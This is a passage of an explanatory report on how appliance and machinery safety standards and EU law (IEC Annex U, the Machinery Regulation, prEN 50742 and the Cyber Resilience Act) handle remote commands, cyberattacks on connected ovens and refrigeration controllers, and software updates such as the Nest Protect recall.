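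To block commands from strangers, Annex U requires the oven to identify the user or device, verify that identity, and only then allow remote communication. Cryptography protects both the login and the messages that follow. Somebody nearby might still record a genuine "preheat" message and send it again later. The copy would pass the identity check, so the maker also has to include a counter or time stamp that lets the oven reject old messages. A time limit would also stop delayed commands, like the charging commands that German researchers delivered almost 48 hours late. UL Solutions notes that Annex U doesn't list acceptable cryptographic techniques. Makers can therefore replace a method that somebody breaks, but the laboratory has to make much of the judgement about whether a design is good enough.

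Finally, an intruder who has stolen the owner's password or taken over the maker's servers can send properly identified and encrypted messages that pass Annex U's checks on the sender. If the intruder can also install new firmware, only physical parts can still prevent overheating. A one-shot fuse would stop the heating permanently. A self-resetting cut-out would keep the temperature down for a while. The general appliance standard requires such cut-outs to last at least 300 operations, though the parts covering particular appliances can change that number. A cut-out that opened every five minutes would reach 300 operations in 25 hours.

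The commands to June's ovens would probably have passed all the checks on the sender too, since the company said they came from the owners. An older rule is more useful against accidental commands. Even before its 2020 edition, the standard required that, unless remote operation is harmless, someone must enable it with a control on the appliance itself, and the appliance must show that this setting is on. Under this rule, an owner who tapped the wrong button in bed could have heated the oven only if someone had already enabled remote operation. American makers mostly follow American standards, so June may never have had to meet this rule.

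### The European rules for machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, covers factory machines, robots and most commercial equipment with moving parts. It excludes most domestic appliances, including household ovens. Under the Regulation, connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Makers must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also keep evidence of changes to that software. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard.

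The last duty is a large change for safety engineers, who have usually considered only foreseeable faults and misuse. It also has no obvious limit. After the attacks of October and November 2026, a maker of commercial freezers could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable for someone to guess a default password.

A European draft standard, prEN 50742, gives makers a way to meet these requirements. *Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) explains its safety-related security levels, which depend on what would happen if somebody corrupted the safety function. Level 0 needs no special measures because the machine is isolated or the function does not affect safety. Level 1 protects against accidents and low-effort interference, level 2 against deliberate manipulation by moderately capable attackers, and level 3 against sophisticated attackers in highly connected systems.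 Level 4 may be added for extreme cases. As with the exemption in Annex U, makers have much less to prove if they leave the machine unconnected.

From level 1 upwards, the tested set-up added a short code to each safety message that only a device with the secret key could calculate. Unlike an ordinary checksum, this code also protects against forged messages. The tests used a wireless system that links sensors and emergency stops to a controller every 5 milliseconds. Calculating the code raised the average delay only from 1.50 to 1.86 milliseconds, and the main drawback was the longer messages.

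| Messages carry | Devices per radio track | Tracks needed for 40 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 8 | 5 |
| Data and ordinary safety checks | 4 | 10 |
| Data, safety checks and security code | 2 | 20 |

The safety checks that such systems need anyway account for four of the six lost devices, although the paper's abstract attributes the whole fall from eight devices to two to security. The figures are for one short cycle time, and a slower process could fit in more devices. Even so, a factory manager who has to buy twice as much radio equipment for security has reason to ask whether a particular emergency stop needs to be wireless.

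Beuster and colleagues also found that Wi-Fi was faster on average than a private 5G network but occasionally took more than 70 milliseconds to deliver a message. Because a late message makes the safety controller stop the machine, an intruder can halt production by jamming the radio, without breaking any cryptography. For some machines, such as walking robots, stopping is itself a hazard.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

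The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general law on the security of connected products, including ovens. Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the law's scope as hardware and software whose foreseeable use involves a direct or indirect data connection, including components sold separately. A refrigeration controller that a contractor buys and installs is therefore a product in its own right under the law.

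Makers must ship products in a secure default configuration and protect commands and settings against unauthorised changes. The Act's annexes also require them to keep fixing vulnerabilities without delay after the sale and, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from updates that change what the product does. This separation helps safety engineers because a laboratory can judge the effect of a small security fix on an oven's heating tests far more easily than the effect of a release that also adds ten cooking programs.

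The Act also requires the maker to provide these fixes for a support period of at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. The buyer must be able to see the period's end date at the time of purchase.

According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a maker that learns someone is exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe security incident, the final report is due within a month.

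### Dates and attempts to delay them

The European rules start at different times, and most don't reach equipment that is already in use.

| Rule | Start | Products already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules for radio equipment | 1 August 2025 | Not covered |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Covered |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Not covered unless substantially modified |
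| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | 11 December 2027 | Not covered unless substantially modified |

The rules for radio equipment apply to any oven with Wi-Fi, but they have little to do with the dangers of heat. Appliance & HVAC Report's *EU Compliance* (2026) lists their aims as preventing harm to networks, protecting personal data and preventing fraud. The reporting duties began on schedule, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced.

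The date for machinery has moved once, when a correction changed it from 14 to 20 January 2027, according to the machine safety consultancy IBF Solutions. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint industry paper published that January, asked for a much longer delay to the cybersecurity requirements. CECIMO, which represents European makers of machine tools, argued that companies might interpret some of the new requirements differently because these also had to fit with other new EU laws. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the request. According to IBF Solutions, it replied that hazards from remote access had been known since the 2006 directive, and that companies which had not prepared by now would not do so with more time.

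Both arguments have some merit. Machine makers are being asked to meet a legal duty, and the standard that explains it was still a draft when Beuster and colleagues described it in 2026. But the duty dates from 2023, and the attacks on refrigeration have since shown the harm that delay can cause.

As of December 2026, lawmakers do not appear to have granted the postponement. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* stressed that the date for machinery had not moved, and a Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the Digital Omnibus on AI also gives 20 January 2027. That law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, will place the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery in the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). This would matter for a learned program that decides when a robot must stop, because such a program performs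 a safety function.

### What would have applied to the supermarkets

When the October attack came, the reporting duty was the only one of these duties that clearly covered the old refrigeration controllers, and it had been in force for a month. It applies to products sold before the Act, so a maker that learned of the attack at noon on Monday 12 October had to send an early warning by noon on Tuesday and the full notification by noon on Thursday, eighteen days before the November attacks.

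It is less clear what the maker would have had to report. A password the factory sets for every unit is probably a vulnerability under the Act, but a weak password the store chose is harder to blame on the product. Faster reporting would probably have helped little, because the owners had not acted on the warnings they already had. The authorities and the newspapers knew about the French attack on the first day, and more than 100 establishments were still exposed three weeks later.

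The duty to fix flaws doesn't cover older controllers such as the Danfoss AK-SC355, which was phased out in 2016 but still used in stores in 2026. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, explains that the 2006 directive still governs machines first sold in the EU before the January 2027 cutoff, and the Cyber Resilience Act has a similar rule for December 2027. Even if the Act had applied in 2016, a five-year support period could have ended in 2021. The stores would then have been without support, though the end date would have been printed on the paperwork.

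New equipment should be harder to attack, but stores replace controllers slowly. If controllers last fifteen years and stores replace them at an even rate, only a third of those in use in December 2032 will have been sold under the full Act.

The appliance standard would have done even less to protect the food. A freezer cabinet whose heater has a reliable cut-out can pass the electrical tests without relying on software, so Annex U may not apply to it, and thawing the food creates no electrical hazard. The Machinery Regulation is likewise mainly about danger to people. It should require a maker to prevent a remote command from starting a fire, but an eight-hour defrost that only ruins the stock may not count as a hazardous situation. Of the rules described here, the Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering this failure, since it protects settings even when nobody could get hurt.

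### An update that made 440,000 alarms safer

An internet connection also lets a maker correct a hazard that would otherwise stay in people's homes for years. In spring 2014, Nest, whose thermostats later failed after a faulty update, found such a hazard in laboratory tests of its smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, the Nest Protect. Owners could silence a nuisance alarm by waving a hand beneath the device, but other movements might also trigger this feature and delay the alarm during a real fire.

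Nest stopped selling the alarm and sent an update that switched the feature off in every unit connected to the internet. In May, the CPSC announced a formal recall of about 440,000 alarms. Nobody had reported an injury. Owners of connected alarms had to do almost nothing and kept a working smoke alarm throughout, whereas an ordinary recall might have had them take the alarm down and mail it back.

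Most owners never respond to an ordinary recall. CPSC staff estimated in 2017 that consumers had corrected only about 6% of the recalled products in their hands. When the makers of drip coffeemakers learned that their thermal fuses aged badly, they had no way to remotely fix the machines already in a million kitchens.

The case has limits as evidence. The update removed a hazard that software had helped to create, since an alarm with a plain push button would not have had it. Alarms that had never been connected didn't receive the update, so their owners had to act themselves. Switching off a feature is also much easier than repairing a worn part. An update cannot refit a loose fan blade, though it might stop a heater from running when the fan slows down.

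Another drawback of remote repair, according to CPSC staff, is that makers can fix products without telling owners or the commission. Other makers then learn nothing from the fault, and much of the older safety record rests on reported faults. One commenter at the commission's 2018 hearing had the opposite worry, that companies would have to issue a recall notice for every security bug they fixed. Nest avoided both problems, for a fault that clearly affected safety, by issuing an immediate update and then a public recall.

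### Four criticisms and the replies

The new rules have been slow to take effect. The sixth edition of the appliance standard came out in 2020, a year after the ovens turned on, and makers could go on using older versions for years. The sixth edition can be used only with companion standards that committees have rewritten to match it. Each covers one type of appliance, so a kettle maker may have to wait for the kettle standard. In India, the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) let its 2008 standard remain in use alongside the new one until 23 February 2026, almost five and a half years after the IEC published the sixth edition.

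Committee members can answer that they wrote Annex U six years before the supermarket attacks, so adoption took longer than drafting. Slowness also has benefits, because a flawed test can force thousands of manufacturers into a bad design. Most of those who commented at the CPSC's hearing preferred voluntary standards because the technology was still new, an argument that was more persuasive in 2018 than it is now. In Europe, a law sets the goal and a deadline, and the standards fill in the method. This puts pressure on the committees but causes some confusion when the deadline arrives before the standards.

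Cost is another complaint. The IEC charges 475 Swiss francs for the 210 pages of the general standard, and a maker also needs the amendment and the standard for its type of appliance. This is trivial next to the cost of laboratory tests, but it matters more to independent researchers, repair firms and buyers, who would have to pay to find out what "tested to IEC 60335-1" means. The standards bodies reply that sales fund their work. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest justified free access to four European safety standards that support EU law, and the same reasoning could extend to others. The case for free access is stronger for security standards, because researchers outside the companies found most of the flaws in robots and refrigeration controllers described above.

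Critics also object that laboratories check a product before it is sold, but its software keeps changing afterwards. The IEC's note on repeating tests after a software change helps only if the maker applies it honestly, and buyers cannot tell whether it has. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to keep evidence of software changes, which would at least let an investigator find out what software was running at the time of an accident. The Cyber Resilience Act goes further and imposes duties that last through the support period. Neither law requires a laboratory to approve each release, which would be impractical for most household products if they are updated monthly.

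Appliance standards give the least guidance on what happens when software support ends. In 2018, Federal Trade Commission staff suggested that makers tell buyers how long updates will last. Kaye and Midgett wanted makers to state the hazards of using a product beyond its expected life. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act will make the end date visible, but a good oven can last fifteen years, and if it received updates for only five, it would be unsupported for the other ten.

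The best reply is Annex U's principle that safe operation must not depend on the connection. When updates end for an oven that meets it, the owner can turn off the Wi-Fi and keep using it as an ordinary oven, with the same cut-outs it had when it was tested. That works if the owner learns that support has ended and the oven has a setting that turns the radio off completely. A maker could also have the radio switch itself off on the support end date unless the owner chooses otherwise. Some owners would be annoyed to lose the app, but a neglected oven would be harder to reach over the network.
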